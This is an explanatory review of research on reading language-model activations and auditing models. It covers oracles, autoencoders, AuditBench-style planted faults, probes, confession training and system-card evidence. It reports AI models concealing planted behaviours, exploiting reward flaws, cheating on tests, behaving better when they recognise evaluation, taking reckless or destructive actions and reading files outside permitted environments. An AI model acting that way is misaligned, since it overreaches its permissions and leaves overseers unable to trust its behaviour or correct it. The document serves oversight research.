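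Oracles don't normally indicate how confident they are, but a user can estimate this by asking the same question several times and checking how often the answers agree. Bauer and colleagues tried this on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without writing it. Single answers were right 46.6 percent of the time. When they drew ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3 percent of the answers were right, but only 19.4 percent of the cases remained. Out of 100 cases, a user would get about 18 right answers and 1 wrong one, instead of 47 right and 53 wrong. This suits someone who will act on each answer, but it leaves most questions unanswered.

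*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways of estimating confidence on the secret-word task. When the oracle wrote freely, agreement among 20 answers was the best-calibrated estimate. When the user could list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one was better.

Yes-or-no questions need similar care, because some oracles answer "No" to almost any question. On a test for flattery in a chain of thought, one oracle's answers were only 50 percent accurate, but the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" separated the cases well, with an AUC of 0.83.

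### Descriptions that rebuild the activation

Unlike an oracle, a natural language autoencoder describes an activation without the user having to know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Each autoencoder has a verbalizer, which writes the description, and a reconstructor, which rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Both networks start as copies of the model under study.

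The copies produce nonsense at first, so the researchers start with ordinary examples. They have Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one, and train both networks on these guesses. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor get closer to the original. A penalty keeps the writing close to its initial style. The researchers measure success by the share of variation in the activations that the descriptions preserve:

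variance explained = 1 − (average ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖²) / (average ‖**h** − **h̄**‖²)

Here **h** is the original activation, **ĥ** is the rebuilt one and **h̄** is the average activation. The score is 0 for a reconstructor that always produces the average and 1 for a perfect one. It is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training, and the autoencoders in the study ended at 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions can reveal something that affects the output. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". At the end of that line, the description mentioned a rabbit, the word Claude would normally use for the rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and steered Claude with the difference between them. About half of the time, Claude then ended the next line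 with "mouse" or "house". The descriptions also helped developers fix an early version of Claude that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, by suggesting a cause that led them to faulty training data.

The details are much less reliable. For a text on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims were more often true when they concerned general themes or recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The reconstructions improved during training, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

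The verbalizer also writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce five million tokens. Somebody would then have to read or summarise that text.

### What a successful reconstruction proves

The CV paragraph passed its check with an invented reason because the program did not need that reason to recover the scores. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes a similar argument about activations. A description may identify an activation, for example by saying that it responds to "sorry" and "unfortunately", and also make a claim about its role, such as that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the identifying words. The score does not directly depend on whether the claim about bad news is true. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating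 the reader's social class, would change the score only if the new wording changed the reconstructed activation.

An experiment on a model can test an explanation of its behavior. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the answer "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". This suggests that the Texas feature helped produce the original answer.

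Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from their descriptions and found that losing true claims harmed the reconstruction more than losing false ones. They conclude that the reconstructor can weakly distinguish true claims from false ones. But deleting a false claim also did more harm when the claim was related to the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* instead takes this as a sign that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text's topic, since true claims tend to be closest. The test covered only claims about the input text, so it provides no direct evidence about claims concerning what the model was doing.

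The couplet experiment partly answers this criticism, because editing the description changed what Claude wrote. The critics accept that the description pointed to a state that affects the output, but they don't accept that this shows it describes the state's role correctly. They make the same point about an experiment in which Claude's instructions rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made Claude choose odd numbers more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as evidence of a belief about the reward, but the edit might instead have worked like a new instruction. An auditor who wants to report what the model believed needs to know which explanation is right, though a developer who only wants to change the behaviour may not.

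The criticism is right about the reconstruction score, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not treat that score as proof either. They used the descriptions to suggest hypotheses and checked their case studies with other methods. The disagreement matters most where no independent check exists, for example when nobody knows whether a model has a hidden goal. The subtitle of Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", which could easily give readers too much confidence in the descriptions.

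The critics suggest editing the claim about an activation's role and checking whether the reconstructed activation changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether it behaves as the claim implies. The critics also suggest listing claims about an activation's role separately from the words that identify it, and marking untested claims as hypotheses.

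Another way to avoid relying on a description is to use texts that activate the pattern. De Schamphelaere and colleagues' system writes such texts, and anyone with access to the model can run it on them and measure whether they produce the intended activation. In one test, a language model had to pick the concept behind a steering vector from ten options. It was right 95.8 percent of the time with eight of these texts, 92.8 percent with natural language autoencoder descriptions, and 61.4 percent with passages from a search. The difference between the top two was not statistically significant. The texts show what is enough to produce an activation, so they are no better than descriptions as evidence of what the activation does next.

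### Systems that are readable from the start

Developers can avoid much of this translation by building a system whose decisions pass through readable concepts. A language model proposes the concepts and judges whether each one applies to a text, and a simple formula makes the decision. The clinic's score for chest pain has the same form. A bank could use such a system to sort customers' messages:

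urgency = 2 × (reports missing money) + 1 × (mentions a deadline) − 2 × (asks for general information)

A message that reports missing money and mentions a deadline scores 3. The calculation is the explanation, so no separate account can add a false reason. But the formula ignores anything outside its three concepts, so a message that reports a stolen card might score 0 if the customer has not lost any money yet. The bank can measure how much accuracy this loses by comparing the system with a classifier that uses the whole message, then add concepts for the cases the system gets wrong.

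The named concepts don't always determine the result in the way their names suggest. Suppose the system gives each concept a value between 0 and 1 and learns these values together with the final decision. The difference between 0.62 and 0.68 for "mentions a deadline" could then carry information unrelated to deadlines. Readable text can have the same problem. In natural language autoencoders, false claims on a related topic still helped the reconstructor. The bank could test for this by restricting every concept to yes or no and checking whether accuracy falls, or by correcting a wrong concept by hand and checking whether the decision changes as it should. Even if the system passes, the formula explains only the last step, not how the language model judged that a message reports missing money.

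*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) divides the task of reading activations into two steps. One model turns an activation back into text, and another answers questions from that text without seeing the activation or the original passage. The text therefore determines the answer. If the text gives the wrong host for an awards ceremony, a user can see that the error arose in the first step.

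The two-step system was less accurate at first, scoring 2 to 5 points out of 100 lower than a similar one-step system in four comparisons. The one-step system had trained directly on questions, which may explain some of the gap. Further training with rewards for useful reconstructions raised one two-step version's score from 46 to 61, compared with 49 for the one-step system. But its texts became harder to read, as the share consisting largely of repeated phrases rose from under 1 percent to 28 percent. The model that supplied the rewards also graded the final test, which may have exaggerated the improvement. The test measures how well the system recovers the input, which users often already have.

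Errors can also build up from one step to the next. If each of three steps is right 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right only 86 percent of the time. A person can correct a faulty step, but this changes the result only if later steps depend on it. In the hiring system described earlier, which extracts facts from each CV and ranks applicants by a fixed rule, correcting an applicant's years of experience changes her score directly. If a language model did the ranking and could still read the CV, the correction might have no effect. The employer could test this by changing one extracted fact at a time and checking whether the ranking changes.

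## Do explanations help overseers find problems in a model?

Someone deciding whether a new language model is safe to release often doesn't know what to test, unlike an employer that already suspects its hiring system of ignoring corrections. The model may flatter users, invent citations or favour one country's interests only in situations that nobody has tried, and asking it about this may produce a denial.

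An explanation could narrow an overseer's search for problems. If it reveals something unexpected in a model's activations during a harmless conversation, the overseer knows what to ask about next. The simpler alternative is to chat with the model, or to have another model send it many varied prompts and read the replies. To be worth using, explanations have to help overseers find problems that these methods would miss, or find the same problems sooner.

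### Audits with a planted problem

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults, so it is hard to tell what an audit has missed. Researchers therefore train a fault into a model and see whether auditors who don't know about it can find it. Marks and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2025. Their model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this. Three of four human teams worked out what it was doing. The auditors' tools included sparse autoencoders, but also behavioural tests and analysis of the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. A team also can't repeat such a test once it knows the answer.

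In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the test repeatable by using a language model as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour they made four models, 56 in all. Two of the four learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and two from example conversations. They then trained both models in each pair not to confess to the behaviour, one more strongly than the other.

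The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The researchers gave it either only chat access to the target or chat access plus one of 12 tools, and ran each of these 13 configurations 16 times per target. The investigator ended each run by submitting ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour.

Five of the tools were white-box, including sparse autoencoders, activation oracles (which answer questions about activations), and steering meant to make the target more honest. The others prompted the target in different ways. Three of these also had a version in which a helper model, instead of the investigator, wrote a varied set of prompts. Another tool supplied summaries of conversations that Petri, an automated auditing program, had already held with the target.

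| Configuration | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and a prompting tool (three tools) | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and the same tools with a helper model | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat and Petri's summaries | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest group of models, those that had learned from documents and had weaker training against confessing. On these models, the five tools found the behaviour in 46.9 percent of runs on average, compared with 40.2 percent for chat alone. The tools made little difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training. On models with the stronger training, they did three to four percentage points worse than chat alone.

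The best black-box tool's success also depended heavily on how the target models were trained. It succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 percent of runs on the two groups trained on documents. Its overall rate of 58.0 percent implies that it succeeded in only about 31 percent of runs on models trained on conversations. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

How much explanations help depends on the behaviour. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. With chat alone, the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoder features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask the right questions, and it succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools that used a helper model. Another behaviour was giving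 Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. None of the white-box tools helped the investigator find this, but with one black-box tool it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned the behaviour.

These success rates are generous, because an overseer given ten guesses would have to check them all. Every target also had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an investigator would raise a false alarm about a sound model. On the other hand, the best models of late 2026 are far stronger than Haiku 4.5 and might make better use of the same tools.

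### Evidence that nobody uses

Some tools produced good evidence that didn't help the investigator, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the "tool-to-agent gap". One reason is that the investigator often didn't use a tool it was given. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the most successful prompting technique without a helper model, the investigator never tried it. It therefore found only about 15 percent of the behaviours that the technique reliably revealed when a helper model applied it.

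Irrelevant output can also distract investigators from useful work. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of these investigators used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. The summaries helped them find a model that deferred to users even when the users were wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17). But they found a model with a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. Honesty steering did more harm, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

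Relevant evidence doesn't lead to a finding unless the investigator forms the right hypothesis. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. The investigator didn't think of cheating, although it would have been easy to confirm.

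People have similar trouble with explanations. Many of Kim and colleagues' participants overlooked contradictions or didn't open the sources. They were only judging single answers, and Marks's teams show that motivated people can solve a much harder problem. But the similarity is a good reason to test an explanation tool with its intended users, because checking whether its output contains the right clue would have missed all three failures in AuditBench.

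The remedy may be similar too, in that making a tool easier to use may matter as much as improving the explanation. A helper model made the prompting tools much more effective, and participants in Warren and colleagues' study often read evidence shown beside the verdict.

### How realistic are planted faults?

A test with a planted fault is informative only if real faults are about as hard to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small models, including false beliefs about baking cakes and a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the models trained to have a given quirk showed it about equally often.

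How often the quirk was identified still depended heavily on how it had been trained into the model. Activation oracles identified it 41.1 percent of the time in the directly trained models, 16.3 percent in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers, and 10.8 percent when the researchers worked it into the model's normal later training, which is probably closer to how a real fault would arise. The best results also generally required comparing the model with a version that lacked the quirk, which overseers of a new model may not have.

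These models have only about a billion weights, and their planted quirks are much simpler than deception. But results vary enough between quirks that a tool's success on one is weak evidence that it will succeed on another, even when both models misbehave equally often.

Planting a fault can also damage the rest of the model. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared two models from the cake-baking set that showed the quirk at the same rate. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other repeated itself. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into likely words, revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). A damaged test model could therefore make a tool look worse than it is, while a quirk added after normal training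 could make it look better. Nobody knows which error is larger in the existing benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues also planted more realistic faults, three biases in answering medical questions. The models favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. An auditing model saw ten biased answers and could then question the target model. Adding any of three white-box tools helped the auditor identify the racial bias, but honesty steering made it worse at identifying the age bias.

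Without white-box tools, the auditor did better on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias more often (a correlation of 0.79). These tools can therefore help most when the reasoning doesn't mention the bias. Once the auditor suspects racial bias, though, it can test for it by changing the patient's race and asking again.

### Faults that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied unexpected behaviour that nobody had planted in the models. Claude looked for such behaviour in models' replies to mostly real user prompts, then edited the prompts to search for the cause. For instance, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because two of its inputs were named "max" and "min". When Claude renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts. An investigation like this costs one or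 two dollars and needs no access to activations.

The researchers used the results of these edits to test three white-box tools: activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation, with or without a tool, and predicted whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. The researchers got the same result with predictors from two other companies, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the set-up.

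The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour. This may explain why the same tools do better on planted faults. A model trained to keep a secret word has that word in its activations even when the word is absent from the conversation, so an auditor can look for anything unrelated to the conversation. By contrast, Gemma's mistake came from words already in the prompt.

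Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined four published cases in which natural language autoencoders had suggested the cause of a behaviour, including the early version of Claude that answered English prompts in Russian. Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The researchers wrote those descriptions knowing the answers, which may have made the causes easier to guess. Still, a developer trying to explain a strange behaviour could reasonably start by asking a strong model for likely causes.

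Their main test let the predictor read activations but not edit the prompt, since editing it would have revealed the answer. In practice anyone can edit the prompt, so overseers need these tools mostly for questions that no edit can settle, and the test covers those only indirectly. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also reports that activation oracles have not clearly helped automated investigators, and it treats making such tools useful to them as an open challenge.

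### Comparing a model with its peers

A method that looks for whatever is unusual in a model has had much better results. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained one sparse autoencoder on four models together and labelled its features, which they call an atlas. When a new model arrives, they reconstruct its activations from the atlas as well as they can and keep what is left over:

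**r** = **h** − **Dz**

Here **h** is the new model's activation on a text, and **z** holds the strengths of the atlas's features on that text. **D** is a matrix fitted to the new model, and **r** is the part of **h** that the shared features can't reproduce. A second sparse autoencoder breaks **r** down into additional features. An auditor would examine these first, since they represent something the four reference models don't share.

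Wu and Che planted three objectives in each of two new models, Mistral and Qwen. The objectives were to promote an invented dessert brand, the ancient theory that planets move on epicycles, and the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The planted objective came first in the ranking of leftover features in all six runs. Two other white-box methods, tested on Mistral, did not rank it first. Intervening on the leftover features stopped the behaviour completely in both models, without affecting the matched controls.

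This is encouraging because a ranked list could spare an investigator much of the noise that caused trouble in AuditBench. However, the researchers had added the objectives through a small amount of extra training, which can leave unusually clear traces. Someone must still interpret the top feature. And if a model promotes a dessert brand often enough, ordinary chat may reveal it without a ranked list.

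The method also found a group of features in Qwen that nobody had planted. They relate to emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting public order before individual rights. Steering with them changed how often Qwen refused political requests and used law-and-order arguments, but there was no change on 100 unrelated prompts. The finding depends on the four reference models and the prompts tested. A fault that all the models share would probably end up in the atlas, where it would not stand out.

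### Training a model to report its objectives

An overseer can also ask the model what it is trying to do, if there is reason to believe the reply. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was right. They then gave it long tasks with an instruction it was told to keep secret, such as to book only American Airlines flights even though these cost far more.

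The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to having a hidden objective when the researchers asked it directly, so its F1 score was 0. The trained version scored 0.98 and confessed to a nonexistent objective in at most 1 percent of cases. By asking further questions, the researchers recovered between 28 and 100 percent of the objective's details from the trained version, depending on the task, and none from the original. A separate model that only read the transcripts for signs of trouble detected almost nothing, but the researchers had chosen the tasks because they were hard to catch this way.

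Such a confession could help a company decide whether to accept an agent's work. But the secret was in the model's instructions, so anyone who can read those doesn't need to ask the model. The study did not test the harder case, an objective that a model acquired in training and may not be able to put into words. The training also made the model less likely to follow the developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them. It followed them 61 percent of the time, down from 72 percent. A company could avoid this by training only a copy of the working model and questioning the copy after it has read the transcript, but the copy recovered fewer details.

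Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The models improved a great deal, but only to about the level of Opus reading the same conversation. A model trained on the same data about a different model predicted that model's behaviour just as well. Training on self-reports can therefore improve a model's predictions without giving it any special access to its own workings.

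### Probes as monitors

Once overseers know what to look for, a probe can watch for it at very little cost. A simple probe computes one score from an activation the model has already produced:

score = **w** · **h** + *b*

The weights **w** and the constant *b* come from training on labelled examples. If **h** contains 8,000 numbers, the probe needs about 8,000 multiplications. A separate monitor with eight billion weights needs about eight billion multiplications for every token it reads.

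Overseers usually use probes to decide which requests to examine more closely. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are dangerous, and a probe catches 90 percent of them but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. It would flag 90 dangerous requests and 999 harmless ones, so only about 8 percent of its flags would be right. Blocking every flagged request would annoy many innocent users, but a stronger model could check just the 1,089 flagged requests instead of all 100,000. Google DeepMind reported in January 2026 that it had deployed probes in Gemini to detect misuse, and that the change from short to long inputs was difficult for existing probe designs.

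A black-box classifier that reads the text could often make the same decision as a probe. In AxBench, probes detected concepts in text only slightly better than prompting or word counts did. The probe's main advantage in such cases is that it takes less compute. Probes are more useful when the text doesn't contain the relevant information. For example, Brink and colleagues' probes predict whether an answer came from a document or from memory, which can help a system choose which answers to check again.

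A flag also gives an overseer very little detail, so they still have to investigate. A probe for deception might produce a high score, but as Li and colleagues point out, it can't show what the model is hiding.

### Interpretability in system cards

Developers now publish some interpretability evidence in their models' system cards. Anthropic used internal features to monitor Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, during training. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of the system card, an automated pipeline regularly sampled training transcripts and tracked features for concepts such as deception, cheating to earn reward, and distress. This can help developers decide which transcripts to read. A language model could also check the same transcripts for suspicious behaviour, so the features are most useful when the text looks innocent.

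The cards also describe using interpretability to check whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, describes how Anthropic looked for signs of this recognition in the activations, even when the model didn't mention it, then suppressed those signs to see whether the behaviour changed. The card reports that suppression increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in other recent models.

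The white-box test helps show how far to trust good test results. A black-box check can't fully replace it, because developers can make their tests more realistic but can't be sure that the model didn't recognize them as tests. Steering often has side effects, so the white-box test needs a control that changes unrelated activations by the same amount, to check whether the interference alone makes the model behave worse.

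In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware at the time that these were transgressions. Whether it was aware could affect how to correct the behaviour, since a model that doesn't recognise a boundary needs different training from one that ignores it. But overseers can see the actions without looking inside the model, and the claim about awareness is much harder to check. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods used on Mythos Preview, lists features with labels such as "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". A feature with that label might be active because the model represents its own action as wrong, or just because wrongdoing is the topic.

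Karvonen and colleagues note that the cards for Mythos 5 and an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, use interpretability on questions whose answers nobody knows, and that Anthropic hedges most of the examples. The hedging is appropriate because similar tools did poorly on questions with known answers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, devotes about four of the 49 pages in its alignment chapter to white-box analyses, under the heading of how reliable the assessment is. The alignment findings in the card's summary come from behavioural tests, monitoring of the model in use, and an outside tester who saw the model exploit a flaw to read files outside its permitted environment. Anthropic had also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

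## How should the usefulness of an explanation be measured?

An explanation can pass one test of its usefulness and fail another. Suppose a shop's chatbot drafts replies for the staff to send. A customer wants to return a coat bought in a sale 40 days ago, and the chatbot refuses a refund, explaining that the limit is 30 days. The answer is right, but nobody has noticed that the chatbot refuses refunds on all sale items, although the shop's policy allows them. The table shows how the chatbot's explanation would do on four common tests.

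| Test | Procedure | Result for the coat |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human rationales | Ask people which part of the policy justifies the answer | Pass: they also choose the 30-day limit |
| Intervention on the supposed cause | Change 40 days to 20 and ask again | Fail: the chatbot still refuses |
| Simulatability | See whether the explanation helps someone predict other answers | Fail: a reader expects a refund after 20 days |
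| Improvement in a decision | See whether staff decide better which replies to send | Pass: they check the limit and send a correct reply |

The last test matters most for the employee handling this customer. A developer who wants to know how the chatbot will treat other customers needs the second and third tests.

Agreement with human rationales measures how plausible an explanation is. A model that reaches its answers in an unusual way would score badly even if its explanations were perfectly faithful.

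Interventions give better evidence about causes. For heat maps, researchers often use two versions:

comprehensiveness = *p*(answer | full input) − *p*(answer | input without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = *p*(answer | full input) − *p*(answer | highlighted words only)

A good heat map scores high on the first measure and low on the second. But deleting words can leave text unlike anything the model normally sees, and its answer may change for that reason alone. A test in which the answer stays the same can also mislead, because the model may have had two reasons that were each sufficient. If the chatbot refuses both late returns and sale items, and a sale item is returned late, changing the date won't change the refusal, even though an explanation that cited the date was partly right.

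These tests can rank real methods differently. Sun compared heat maps that score single words, word pairs and phrase pairs, on fact-checking and a similar task. The phrase-pair maps did best on most measures, including agreement with human annotations, but did poorly on comprehensiveness, where the single-word maps did best. A developer's choice of method could therefore depend on which measure they used.

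### Predicting what the model will do

A simulatability test measures how much an explanation improves someone's predictions of a model's answers to related questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses two formulas:

gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it

normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without it)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, the gain is 9 points and the normalised gain is 9/30, or 30 percent. A rise from 95 to 96.5 percent has the same normalised gain but is only 1.5 points, so it helps to report both the gain in points and the normalised gain.

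The study tested explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of related questions, and a panel of five models made the predictions. The explanations raised the panel's accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, a normalised gain of 11 to 36.5 percent. The average normalised gain was 42.8 percent for questions about diabetes but only 6 percent for moral dilemmas.

Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, going straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that the number of deaths was equal and that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

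The researchers also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. This reduced the normalised gain by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for example from 35.9 to 31.7 percent for the GPT-5 family. The researchers interpret the difference as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. But most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply, so a high gain does not by itself show that an explanation describes the model's own process.

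The choice of related questions matters too. Suppose a model's output includes the claim that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The predictor has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation didn't include. The study avoided this problem by using pairs of real records, such as the records of two patients, that differed in at most two details.

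*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation using one test. Three open models with seven or eight billion weights answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. The test used 1,204 pairs of questions. The table shows the gain in predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

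| Explanation | Gain in percentage points, range over three models |
|---|---|
| Model's chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Highest-scoring sentence, quoted in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Highest-scoring sentence and word, in a template | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution result rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Highest-scoring word, in a template | −1.1 to 0.6 |

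Rewriting the attribution result as fluent prose lost most of the benefit of quoting the sentence. Using a language model to make technical findings easier to read may therefore make them less useful.

About three-quarters of the large gain from chains of thought seems to come from information about the passage, such as the fact that it doesn't answer a question, which would help predict any competent model's answers. When GPT-5-mini used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, the average gain was 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama's own answers.

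In a different version of the test, Hong and Roth trained small models to imitate the original ones, with or without explanations in the training data. Chains of thought did well in both versions, but for explanations based on attribution, the two versions agreed only weakly or ranked the results in opposite ways.

People gained much less from explanations in an earlier experiment. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Accuracy rose from 61.4 percent without explanations to 63.4 percent with them, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Participants predicted each answer a second time after reading the explanation, so some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the question again.

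Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question, but they could also distract. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous.

All these tests, like the one Karvonen and colleagues gave to white-box tools, cover only questions that anyone with access to the model could settle by asking the model. For harder questions, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested, failing these tests is a bad sign, but passing them is only mildly reassuring.

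The result can also depend on who makes the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims were often wrong.

### A score for catching wrong answers

Most users need to know whether the answer in front of them is correct, not what the model will answer next. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for error verifiability, which is how well a justification helps users judge whether an answer is correct.

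A baseline reader first judges each answer without its justification. This sorts the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the baseline reader judged it correctly. A reader who sees the justifications then judges the same answers, and the score is the average of that reader's accuracy in the four groups:

balanced score = ¼ × (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + *a*₄)

In this invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers and 900 of them are right. The last two columns show how often each reader judges the answers correctly.

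| Group | Answers | Reader who accepts everything | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and the baseline reader accepted it | 800 | 100% | 95% |
| Right, but the baseline reader rejected it | 100 | 100% | 70% |
| Wrong, and the baseline reader rejected it | 40 | 0% | 90% |
| Wrong, but the baseline reader accepted it | 60 | 0% | 60% |

The reader who accepts everything judges 900 answers correctly, or 90 percent. The careful reader judges 902 correctly, which looks like almost no improvement. On the balanced score, the first reader gets ¼ × (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 0.5, and the careful reader gets ¼ × (0.95 + 0.70 + 0.90 + 0.60) = 0.79.

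The 0.5 does not depend on the model's accuracy, because each group counts equally regardless of size. Someone who rejects everything also scores 0.5, and so does someone who ignores the justifications and repeats the baseline reader's verdicts.

Equal weights let a few unusual cases move the score, because 40 answers in the example count as much as 800. They also imply that accepting a wrong answer is no worse than rejecting a right one, which would be a poor assumption for drug doses.

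Zhu and colleagues used three language models as readers and averaged their results. They first followed two open models through training. The table shows the results for Tulu3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Preference training teaches a model to produce the kind of answer raters prefer.

| Stage of training | Model's accuracy | Balanced score | Readers' accuracy on wrong answers that fooled the baseline reader |
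|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 32.4% | 0.737 | 0.703 |
| After training on example answers | 65.9% | 0.854 | 0.717 |
| After preference training | 82.2% | 0.823 | 0.602 |
| Released version | 88.2% | 0.839 | 0.656 |

Preference training made the model much more accurate but made its remaining errors harder to catch. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training makes all justifications more fluent, including those for wrong answers. Another possibility is that the remaining errors are on harder problems, where mistakes may be more difficult to spot however they are written.

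The study concludes that training after pre-training leaves verifiability unchanged or lowers it, but its detailed results are more mixed. The released versions of both models scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher than the pre-trained versions on all four sets of questions, and most of that gain came from training on example answers. Preference training lowered the score on GSM8K for both models but raised it slightly on the other three sets.

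The results are more consistent within individual groups. In all eight comparisons, preference training made readers better at recognising right answers that the baseline reader had rejected, but worse at rejecting wrong answers it had caught. The justifications mostly made readers more willing to accept answers. Explanations had a similar effect on people in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

More accurate models did not reliably get higher scores. On the MMLU knowledge test, DeepSeek-V3 answered 83.3 percent of the questions correctly and scored 0.563, while the much smaller OLMo2-7B answered 56.3 percent correctly and scored 0.654. Readers with DeepSeek's justifications caught only 5 percent of the wrong answers that had fooled the baseline reader.

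One exception was Llama 4 Maverick, which had the highest score of the seven models on a set of competition mathematics problems, with an accuracy of 90.3 percent. Some of the low scores also depend on very few errors. Each set had 200 questions, so a model that is right 98 percent of the time gets only about four wrong.

Zhu and colleagues then tried to improve the justifications without changing the answers. Rewriting them as numbered steps, in formal language, or more concisely, lowered the score on GSM8K for all three models. On the other datasets, the effects were small and mixed. Making the wording less confident when the model was less certain usually raised the score by less than 0.02, and making every justification sound uncertain worked about as well.

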